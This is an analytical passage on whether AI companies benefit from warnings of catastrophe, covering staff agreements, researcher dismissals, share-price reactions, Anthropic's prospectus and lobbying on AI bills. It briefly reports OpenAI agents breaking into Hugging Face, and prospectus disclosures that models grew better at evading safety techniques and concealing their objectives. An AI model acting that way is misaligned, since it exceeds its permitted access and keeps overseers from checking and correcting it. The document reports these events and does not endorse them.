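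Altman and Amodei both struck a more optimistic tone in autumn 2024, which would be odd if fear were the best way to attract investors. In September Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, which didn't mention extinction and named only one drawback of AI, its effect on jobs. Amodei's essay on AI's benefits appeared the following month, when Anthropic was trying hard to raise money. He wrote it partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist, so he seems to have thought that sounding pessimistic was a disadvantage.

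The same two men, Altman and Amodei, were warning loudly in September 2026, while their companies prepared to go public. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called the calls for a slowdown "self-serving". According to Slashdot, he argued that warnings work as hype before an IPO, and that a deliberate slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. His argument might explain Altman's and Amodei's warnings, but it doesn't explain why Hassabis and Nadella also supported more caution, since Alphabet and Microsoft had been publicly traded for decades.

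A simpler explanation for the change is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, an attack Altman called a "wake-up call". It would have made executives who follow the evidence more worried, though it might also have led those who follow public opinion to sound more worried.

### Sincere and self-interested at once

Even if every speaker is sincere, their companies may benefit. In June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, Altman said in public that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" before it did. He may have been joking, but an investor who agreed with both predictions would have had a reason to invest.

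A company can also profit from a belief it didn't invent. A firm that sells burglar alarms earns more when people fear burglars, even if it has never mentioned burglars and its owner fears them too. Defenders of the AI companies point out that the fear of AI catastrophe is older than OpenAI. That answers the charge that the companies made up the fear, but not the charge that they make money from it.

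A more serious problem for this view is selection. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are much more likely than others to start or join an AI company. Suppose that in 2015 there were 1,000 talented researchers, of whom 50 thought AI would soon be both very powerful and very dangerous. If half of those 50 joined companies trying to build it, and only one in a hundred of the other 950 did, the companies would have hired 25 believers and about 10 others, so roughly 70% of the staff would sincerely hold an opinion that only 5% of researchers shared. This would happen whether the opinion was true or false, so widespread sincerity inside AI companies is weak evidence that the danger is real.

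Selection explains why people at AI companies believe AI will be powerful better than it explains why they believe it is dangerous. Someone certain that AI would kill everyone would refuse to build it. The companies should therefore attract people who think the danger is real but manageable, and lose them when they stop thinking so, as Anthropic lost Coxon. Those who remain may be too relaxed about the danger, compared with others who expect AI to become very powerful. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the first.

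The selection explanation doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio well. They chose the field decades before anyone could make a fortune from it and became publicly alarmed late in their careers. Journalists are perhaps more likely to quote a frightened pioneer than a calm one, but LeCun, who is calm about the risk, also finds an audience easily.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

How a company treats employees who speak out may show whether it wants warnings. If alarm were good publicity, a company would have little reason to silence the employees who could raise it most convincingly.

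In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested shares, which were often worth millions of dollars.

Altman apologised within days. He said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, Getahun reports. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which he called the episode "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Piper then obtained documents with the equity terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested shares and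 released former staff from the ban.

A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the terms. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he would have taken a considerable risk by lying to a court.

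The agreements are evidence against the simplest version of the advertising view, in which any alarm helps the company. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI specifically wanted to suppress catastrophe warnings, because they banned every kind of criticism, including complaints about pay. A company might also welcome claims that AI is dangerously powerful but not want a former employee to call its managers reckless.

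Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. If fear helped sell AI, communications staff should have wanted more of this research published. However, this is only Kokotajlo's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

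In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public without reprisal. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details of what the companies had done wrong. In the letter, the signers had blamed confidentiality agreements for limiting what they could say. Kokotajlo, for instance, had refused to sign anything new when he left OpenAI but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

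### The dismissals of October 2026

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. It dismissed three more at the start of October 2026, which attracted far more attention because two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate the attack independently. Mikita Balesni had also helped with that investigation, and was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier*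 petition.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said in a post that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the researchers had done (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

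Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra models to The Information, a technology news site. They thought the leak had damaged their own work.

Each of them also gave a separate explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked, and she had reported her mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them,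 and that senior people had supported his work. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three researchers gave much more detail than OpenAI, but they chose what to include. They also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have broken a rule in good faith, or OpenAI could have applied a rule that didn't exist when he acted.

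On either account, the dispute was about who could have particular information. Neither side named the petition as a reason for the dismissals, and Altman had called for a slower pace less than three weeks before they became public. OpenAI seems to tolerate general warnings about AI, even from hundreds of its own staff, but to guard the details of its models and its mistakes much more closely. Outsiders would need those details to check whether the general warnings are true.

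METR's report, which was long, detailed and embarrassing to OpenAI, is some evidence against that reading. A company that only wanted vague warnings would not have invited METR in. Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such work, and said it had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. A better test of OpenAI's intentions is whether it gives evaluators the access Altman promised in September.

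### Where the views part

People on every side can agree that Hubinger believes what he wrote, but they disagree about whether such warnings bring in money. The advertising view is right only if the warnings lead investors or customers to pay more, while defenders of the companies expect the warnings to scare some of those people away. The distraction argument could be right whether or not the warnings bring in money.

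Commentators also disagree about how the warnings affect legislation. Andreessen and Sacks expect fear to produce rules that burden small competitors, while Gebru expects it to weaken the rules on present harms. Those who think the warnings cost the companies money expect bills like Bernie Sanders's, which would stop the companies' main business. Each could be right about different bills, so whether the companies profit depends on what they asked for in each case and what they got.

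The last disagreement is about how much a speaker's interest should count against a claim. Huang dismisses AI leaders' predictions because of their supposed motives, but he has billions of dollars at stake in people believing the opposite. Interest alone can't make a claim false, because both sides have an interest and their opposite predictions can't both be false. Most people in this argument would accept that in principle, as Andreessen did when he conceded that attacking motives is not enough. They still disagree about how much to discount claims from someone who stands to gain, and about what evidence would make up for that interest.

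## What warnings do to investment, share prices and sales

Share prices are the quickest evidence of how investors respond to warnings, because traders react to news within minutes. But in September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so investors who wanted to act on the warnings had to trade shares in companies that supply, fund or compete with the two developers.

### The fall in chip shares on 14 September 2026

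Amodei published his call for a slowdown on a Saturday, so investors in New York first traded on it on Monday 14 September. Nvidia closed 3.4% lower that day. Because Nvidia is so large, its fall dragged the American market down more than any other company's, according to Choe (2026) in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, still lost only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell.

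Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, pointed out that shares in companies selling computing equipment were falling while shares in some of their largest customers were rising. The table shows Roytburg's figures, from shortly before 11:30 that morning, beside Choe's closing figures.

| Company or index | Main interest in AI | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | −3.4% | Close |
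| AMD, Intel, Marvell | Sell chips | −5% to −6% | Morning |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Tracks chip companies | almost −6% | Morning |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Close (Tokyo) |
| SpaceX | Gets part of its business from AI | −2% | Close |
| Amazon | Buys chips for its data centres | about −1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Buys chips for its data centres | almost +2% | Morning |
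| Microsoft | Buys chips for its data centres | +1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | Buys chips for its data centres | about +1.4% | Morning |
| Intuit | Sells software that AI might replace | +5.5% | Close |
| Autodesk | Sells software that AI might replace | +7.8% | Close |
| Adobe | Sells software that AI might replace | +5.3% | Close |

The chipmakers' morning losses probably shrank by the end of the day. The Nasdaq composite, which includes many technology companies, was down 1.3% early on and closed down 0.6%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the technology sector closed down 1.67% and communication services closed up 2.79%. Alphabet and Meta make up much of the communication sector, so their gains had probably grown since the morning.

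Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to spending on data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building them to meet demand if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and still earn money from the ones they have. Amazon's cash flow surged after the pandemic when it similarly cut back on new warehouses. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia, because its revenue comes from what these companies spend. Amazon's shares fell on the Monday, which fits this explanation poorly, although the fall was not much worse than the Nasdaq's early that day.

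Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending would fall at all. He thought Meta, software companies and other model developers would use a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. The rise in software shares fits his view. Shares in Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut these companies, and slower AI progress would give them longer to adapt. Insider Monkey's *The AI Slowdown Trade Has Some Winners* reports that shares in the computer security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also rose. Perhaps investors expected businesses to spend more on protection from the kind of AI agents Amodei had described.

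All of these trades make sense for someone who expects AI to improve more slowly. An investor would not need to expect human extinction to make any of them, and one who did expect it would have had little reason to buy Adobe.

Luria's reasoning applies only partly to Anthropic. Anthropic also buys computing capacity, and a slowdown would let it earn money from its existing models for longer before paying to train new ones. But it has already committed to buying compute, so it has less freedom than Google to stop spending. If Ives is right, a slowdown would also make Anthropic lose some of its lead.

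### One abnormal return, step by step

Nvidia might have fallen a little on 14 September without any news about AI, because the whole market fell. Economists remove that part by calculating an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's change and M is the market's. β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. α is the share's average daily change when the market is flat, which is so small that it hardly matters for a single day.

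The S&P 500 fell 37.00 points, from 7,656.98 to 7,619.98, so M is −37.00 ÷ 7,656.98, or −0.48%. If Nvidia usually moves as much as the market, β is 1, the market accounts for a fall of 0.48%, and the abnormal return is −3.4% + 0.48%, or about −2.9%. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much, β is 2, the market accounts for a fall of 0.97%, and the abnormal return is about −2.4%.

The index also includes Nvidia itself. If Nvidia makes up 8% of the S&P 500, its own fall accounts for 0.27 of the 0.48 percentage points the index lost, and the other companies fell by an average of 0.23%. Measured against those companies, with β still at 1, Nvidia's abnormal return is about −3.2%.

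How unusual these results are depends on how much Nvidia's share price moves on ordinary days. Suppose its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, meaning it stays within 2% of zero on about two days in three. A move of at least 2.4% in either direction would happen on about 22% of days, and one of at least 3.2% on about 11%. Nvidia's fall by itself is therefore weak evidence that the weekend's news mattered.

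The wider pattern is better evidence, because a slowdown would hurt chipmakers and help the companies that rose as chipmakers fell, which were software companies that AI threatens and several of the chipmakers' customers. The falls in individual chipmakers' shares aren't independent evidence, though, because those shares usually rise and fall together.

### What else happened that day

Investors had other bad news on 14 September. Fighting in the Middle East pushed Brent crude oil close to $110 a barrel in the morning, before it settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences other borrowing costs, briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua reported that traders saw an 88% chance of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates that Wednesday. Higher rates reduce the present value of profits that are years away, which hurts fast-growing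 companies most. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) credited the easing of oil prices during the day with helping the market recover.

The abnormal return removes such influences only if they affect Nvidia through the market in the usual way, so it would still include any special sensitivity Nvidia has to interest rates. But the ten-year yield rose only from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98% at the end of the day, and neither oil nor interest rates readily explain why Nvidia fell while Adobe rose. The news about AI probably caused most of that difference.

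President Trump may have limited the damage by writing on Monday that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Investors could take this as a sign that his government would not force developers to slow down.

SoftBank's fall is the hardest to interpret. Altman had supported a slowdown, which might reduce OpenAI's value, but he had also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. That would delay the cash SoftBank hoped to get from its investment. The delay fits poorly with Michael Burry's theory that the warnings were hype before an IPO, because OpenAI joined the call for caution and put off its IPO on the same weekend. It fits better with Burry's other suggestion, that a slowdown could hide weakening growth.

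Along with his warning, Amodei had proposed that the industry improve its models more slowly. An investor who thought the danger was imaginary would still have had reason to sell Nvidia if they thought the proposal might succeed. The days after Coxon's posts on 8 September would be a better test of the effect of a warning alone, since he and Hubinger described the danger without committing any company to slow down.

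Many investors evidently doubted there would be a slowdown. Luria pointed out that the developers had not announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. If most of the market agreed with him, Monday's prices reflected only a small chance of a slowdown, and a firm commitment to one would have hurt Nvidia's share price more.

### Ten years of news about AI risk

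A result from a single day could easily be coincidence, so *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers ten years of news. Shen started with 387,051 articles that the Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term for AI and one word for risk. Such articles made up 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025.

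Shen then used a statistical model to group words that often appear together into 18 topics, treating each article as a mixture of topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each topic and dropped four topics in which fewer than five of those articles discussed harm from AI. Shen compared the vocabulary of the remaining 14 topics with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

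The daily amount of news in a domain is

F = Σ (share of the article on a topic × weight of that topic in the domain)

added up over every article and topic that day. One topic, about elections, government policy and regulation, had a weight of 36% in misinformation. An article that was 60% about this topic would therefore add 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.22, to the day's misinformation news. Shen subtracted the amount that the previous day's figure would predict, which left the surprises.

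Finally, Shen measured how strongly each company's shares had moved with these surprises over the previous three months, and compared the next month's returns. A risk is priced if investors earn a higher average return for holding shares that are exposed to it. Only misinformation risk was reliably priced. The fifth of shares with the most positive exposure earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month (about 6% to 7% a year) more than the fifth with the most negative exposure, after Shen adjusted for standard influences on returns.

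The precise figures make this result look more solid than it is. Before the adjustment, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Shen also tested four domains, and four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. The misinformation factor did pass all 30 versions of a second test and held up in the years before ChatGPT, but the 30 versions reuse much of the same data.

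Shen could not test how catastrophe warnings relate to share prices. None of the 14 topics matched the repository's domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, so there was no daily figure to compare with prices. The Journal did print such stories, and one headline Shen cites is about a "Godfather of AI" who was still worried about human extinction. Presumably these stories shared too many words with articles about companies and regulation to form their own topic.

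The misinformation factor is still relevant to the warnings, because it seems to have measured news about AI policy as much as false information. Its peaks coincided with the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order on AI and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit, which had emphasised existential risk. Shen thinks the news at these peaks made future policy clearer, and that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain. If so, warnings may affect share prices mainly by changing what investors expect from governments. But the factor also covers deepfakes and election interference, so it can't show how much the warnings contributed.

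### What Anthropic told people buying its shares

In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risks from AI exists even "within our organization". Nolan quotes its more specific warnings. Anthropic said autonomous AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Because Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, a misaligned version could damage later models during training. A catastrophe might also cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay.

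These warnings were part of an unusually long list. Risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risks include regulation, competition and even Amodei's reputation. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

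US law encourages companies to warn of risks when they sell shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, requires a prospectus to discuss the important factors that make the shares risky, known as risk factors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company's filing contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully.

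Suppose a company sells $20 billion of shares, and an AI accident later halves their price. If the company had hidden the danger, the buyers might claim up to $10 billion. Lawyers need only a few hours to write a paragraph disclosing the danger in advance. A company would include that paragraph if it feared human extinction, but also if it thought the idea absurd and knew that a judge or jury might disagree.

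The risk factors in a prospectus would be a poor place to advertise, because investors expect them to be gloomy and read about extinction alongside lawsuits and the loss of important customers. Anthropic would gain little by exaggerating the danger there, and would have to defend the exaggeration in court if it misled anyone.

Amodei and Hubinger had already published their fears, so a prospectus from Anthropic that ignored extinction would have been strong evidence for a shareholder suing the company. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had joked about the lawyers' problem in September, with a mock risk factor about employees who frighten the public on social media but might leave if the company stopped them.

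Anthropic's disclosures about its existing models are more informative. Courts give companies more credit for specific warnings than for vague ones, and have let investors sue companies that described a problem as merely possible when it had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A company is unlikely to volunteer this about its main product without evidence. The disclosure supports one of the reasons people give for fearing an AI catastrophe, though it doesn't show that one will happen.

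### What other large companies disclose

If the law alone produced warnings like Anthropic's, other companies would publish them too. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. It counted a company as acknowledging a risk if the company recognised it in any of the documents, even without describing a plan to deal with it.

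Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a margin of error of about eight points. Companies that did mention risks mostly chose familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Mentions of weapons and cyberattacks were also common, so companies didn't avoid every serious subject. But almost none mentioned AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or developers racing to build AI at the expense of safety.

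Experts had ranked those two risks among the most severe. In an earlier survey, 272 specialists thought 18 of the 24 listed risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than human extinction, so the answers don't show that the experts expected the outcome Hubinger fears.

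Even among companies that develop general-purpose AI, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, while 85% acknowledged discrimination. Few large listed companies build this kind of AI, so these percentages probably depend on a small number of firms. The sample also did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private when Saeri and colleagues collected the documents, mostly in January and February 2026.

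Large listed companies evidently don't think investors want to hear about catastrophe, which counts against the idea that such warnings raise the share price of any company that makes AI. But most of these companies sell many other things, and their leaders had not published estimates of the chance of human extinction. Alphabet or Microsoft can leave misalignment out of an annual report more easily than Anthropic, which depends almost entirely on one family of models.

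### How the share sale went

Anthropic's offering went ahead about four weeks after the prospectus appeared. Dittman's *Nasdaq Falls 626 Points to Start Nvidia-Anthropic Week* (2026) called the week beginning 16 November the biggest of the year for the stock market. The week began with a 626-point fall in the Nasdaq. Anthropic's shares were trading by 24 November, when they closed sharply lower along with Nvidia's. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) attributed the falls, which followed a rally the day before, to lingering questions about the AI boom.

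The prospectus did not deter enough investors to stop the sale. Nobody can say whether its passages on extinction raised or lowered the price, because there was no sale of the same shares without those passages to compare it with. The fall on 24 November does not show their effect either, since it also hit other technology companies.

Anthropic's listing makes better tests possible because investors can now sell its shares as soon as they read a warning. Researchers can therefore calculate abnormal returns for the company that issued the warning instead of guessing from Nvidia's. An early candidate is Amodei's disclosure on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. But Altman called for limits on superintelligence the same day, so it would be hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's delay from that of his proposal for the whole industry.

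### Warnings and funding rounds

Before November 2026, the clearest measure of investors' opinion of OpenAI and Anthropic was how much they invested. The table lists some well-known investments alongside earlier public statements, including one optimistic essay for comparison.

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI five months later |
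| May 2023 | AI executives sign the extinction statement | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic four months later |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes an optimistic essay, *The Intelligence Age* | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion nine days later, at a valuation of $157 billion |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Anthropic raises $30 billion 17 days later, at a valuation of $380 billion |
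| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos | Anthropic raises $65 billion by the start of June, at a valuation of about $965 billion |
| September 2026 | Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei issue their warnings | Anthropic sells shares to the public in November; OpenAI puts off its own sale to 2027 |

Investors have funded frontier AI in periods of optimism as well as alarm, so a warning that comes close to a funding round doesn't show that fear attracts money. Altman's optimistic essay came even closer to a funding round than Amodei's alarming one did. Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the open letter that began that year's wave of warnings.

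It is hard to tell whether warnings attract investment, mainly because progress in AI can produce both. A much stronger model gives a developer's staff more reason to worry, and it also gives the company more to sell. The skill that made Anthropic's Mythos dangerous also made it valuable, so the company's valuation might have risen just as much if it had released the model without a warning.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, or about 2.5 times, but the size of the rise doesn't show whether a warning contributed to it. Investors often value a growing company at a multiple of its revenue. If that multiple stayed the same, a similar increase in revenue would explain the whole rise. Investors who expected faster growth might also have paid a higher multiple, with or without a warning.

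Fundraising can also lead to more warnings in the press. A company about to raise money attracts journalists, who ask its chief executive about the future and report the frightening parts of the answer.

A warning whose timing was unrelated to the company's progress or finances would be more useful. Coxon's resignation comes closest, but within five days of it Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, so any later change in what investors would pay reflects their statements too.

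### Do customers see danger as power?

The advertising view depends on people treating a dangerous product as a capable one, and customers matter to it as much as investors. Investors, at least, seem to do this with hacking, judging by two trading days in spring 2026. In late March, when Fortune first reported that Mythos existed, CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% in one session and Palo Alto Networks' fell 6%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Investors apparently believed the model was good enough to threaten the security companies' business. On 7 April, Anthropic restricted Mythos and named both companies as launch partners. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2%, their biggest one-day gain in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks' rose nearly 5%.

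These figures are not adjusted for how the rest of the market moved on those days, so they are not abnormal returns. They also concern hacking, where the same capability can be both dangerous and useful, rather than the loss of control that extinction warnings describe.

Ordinary users seem to trust AI less after they learn about its faults. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. Four other groups read cards describing particular risks, either in general terms or in relation to health, and with or without an explanation of how language models produce them. Everyone then watched the same five sample conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

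Reading about the risks reduced trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who had read the cards. The cards about health reduced trust more than the general ones. Participants who knew less about AI had trusted it more to begin with, and the cards had a larger effect on them.

Lower trust did not always change what people wanted to use. After reading the cards, participants' preference for chatbots over ordinary web searches weakened for medical questions and for help with an impairment or illness, but they still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. A company might therefore lose some customers after a warning and keep others who trust its product less but see no better alternative.

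The experiment tested warnings about false or misleading answers, which give users an obvious reason to check what the chatbot says, whereas a warning about extinction does not. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond. Cancelling a subscription would do little to prevent extinction, so a catastrophe warning might have less effect on sales than a warning about bad medical advice. The participants also reported their trust and preferences without spending money, and the cards came from researchers, not from a company describing its own product.

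In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. This gives some support to the idea that warnings of danger make AI seem more powerful. But the experiments measured perceived capability to do harm, and someone could think AI more able to destroy civilisation without expecting it to be better at everyday tasks such as writing emails.

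A reputation for caution may attract some buyers, but Anthropic lost a very large customer in its dispute with the Pentagon, over its restrictions on use rather than its warnings. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a national security risk, which the company is fighting in court. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

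A fairly simple experiment could test the advertising view directly. Researchers could show business buyers the same model at the same price, with the same test results, and tell half of them that its makers think AI could kill everyone. If that half were willing to pay more, the warning would be helping to sell the product. The researchers should also ask buyers how reliable the model seems, because a buyer might think it more powerful and still refuse to give it access to the company's accounts.

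## What the companies have asked of lawmakers, and what they got

Companies' lobbying is easier to check than their marketing. US companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government, legislatures publish successive drafts of a bill, and companies often put their requests in signed letters. Anyone can therefore compare what the frontier developers say about catastrophe with the rules they ask for.

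### The EU AI Act

In September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful AI, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act. The draft placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI objected, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). The public learned of the paper from Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

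Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky task, rather than on whoever builds it. Under that approach, a ten-person company that used OpenAI's model to make a tool for screening job applicants would do most of the paperwork. A large developer can thus burden smaller companies by asking for lighter rules for itself, which is almost the reverse of the licensing scheme that Andreessen and Ng feared.

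Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* judges that the lobbying succeeded. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not call general-purpose systems inherently high-risk. It put "foundation models" in a separate category, as OpenAI had encouraged, and gave their makers fewer duties. But two much larger companies wanted the same change, so OpenAI's contribution is hard to measure. The final law, adopted in 2024, added duties to test for and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

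OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. It wrote the paper before releasing ChatGPT, so it could have sincerely changed its mind by the following spring. Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to excuse. A week after proposing licences in Washington, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days and signed the extinction statement before the end of the month.

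In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta, which had not joined in the warnings, refused.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious American attempt to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and pay for an outside audit every year.

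OpenAI opposed Wiener's bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener answered that the letter didn't criticise a single provision. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm, a16z, also opposed the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now resisting an actual bill.

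Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In a July letter, it asked them to drop a planned state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing a developer before any harm had happened. The legislature removed the agency, narrowed the power to sue, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

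Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered his company. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter of support, some of them in open disagreement with their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and thought smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

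SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish and follow their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025.

OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed SB 53. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom, asking California to count companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with the federal government. It got a small part of this, because the final law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill. A member company can leave such opposition to its association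 and avoid arguing in public against a safety law.

### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a much tougher form than the one that will take effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

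Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who helped write it, replied that it didn't apply to smaller companies. Clark's comment counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, though a large company that dislikes a bill can find it useful to speak up for small ones.

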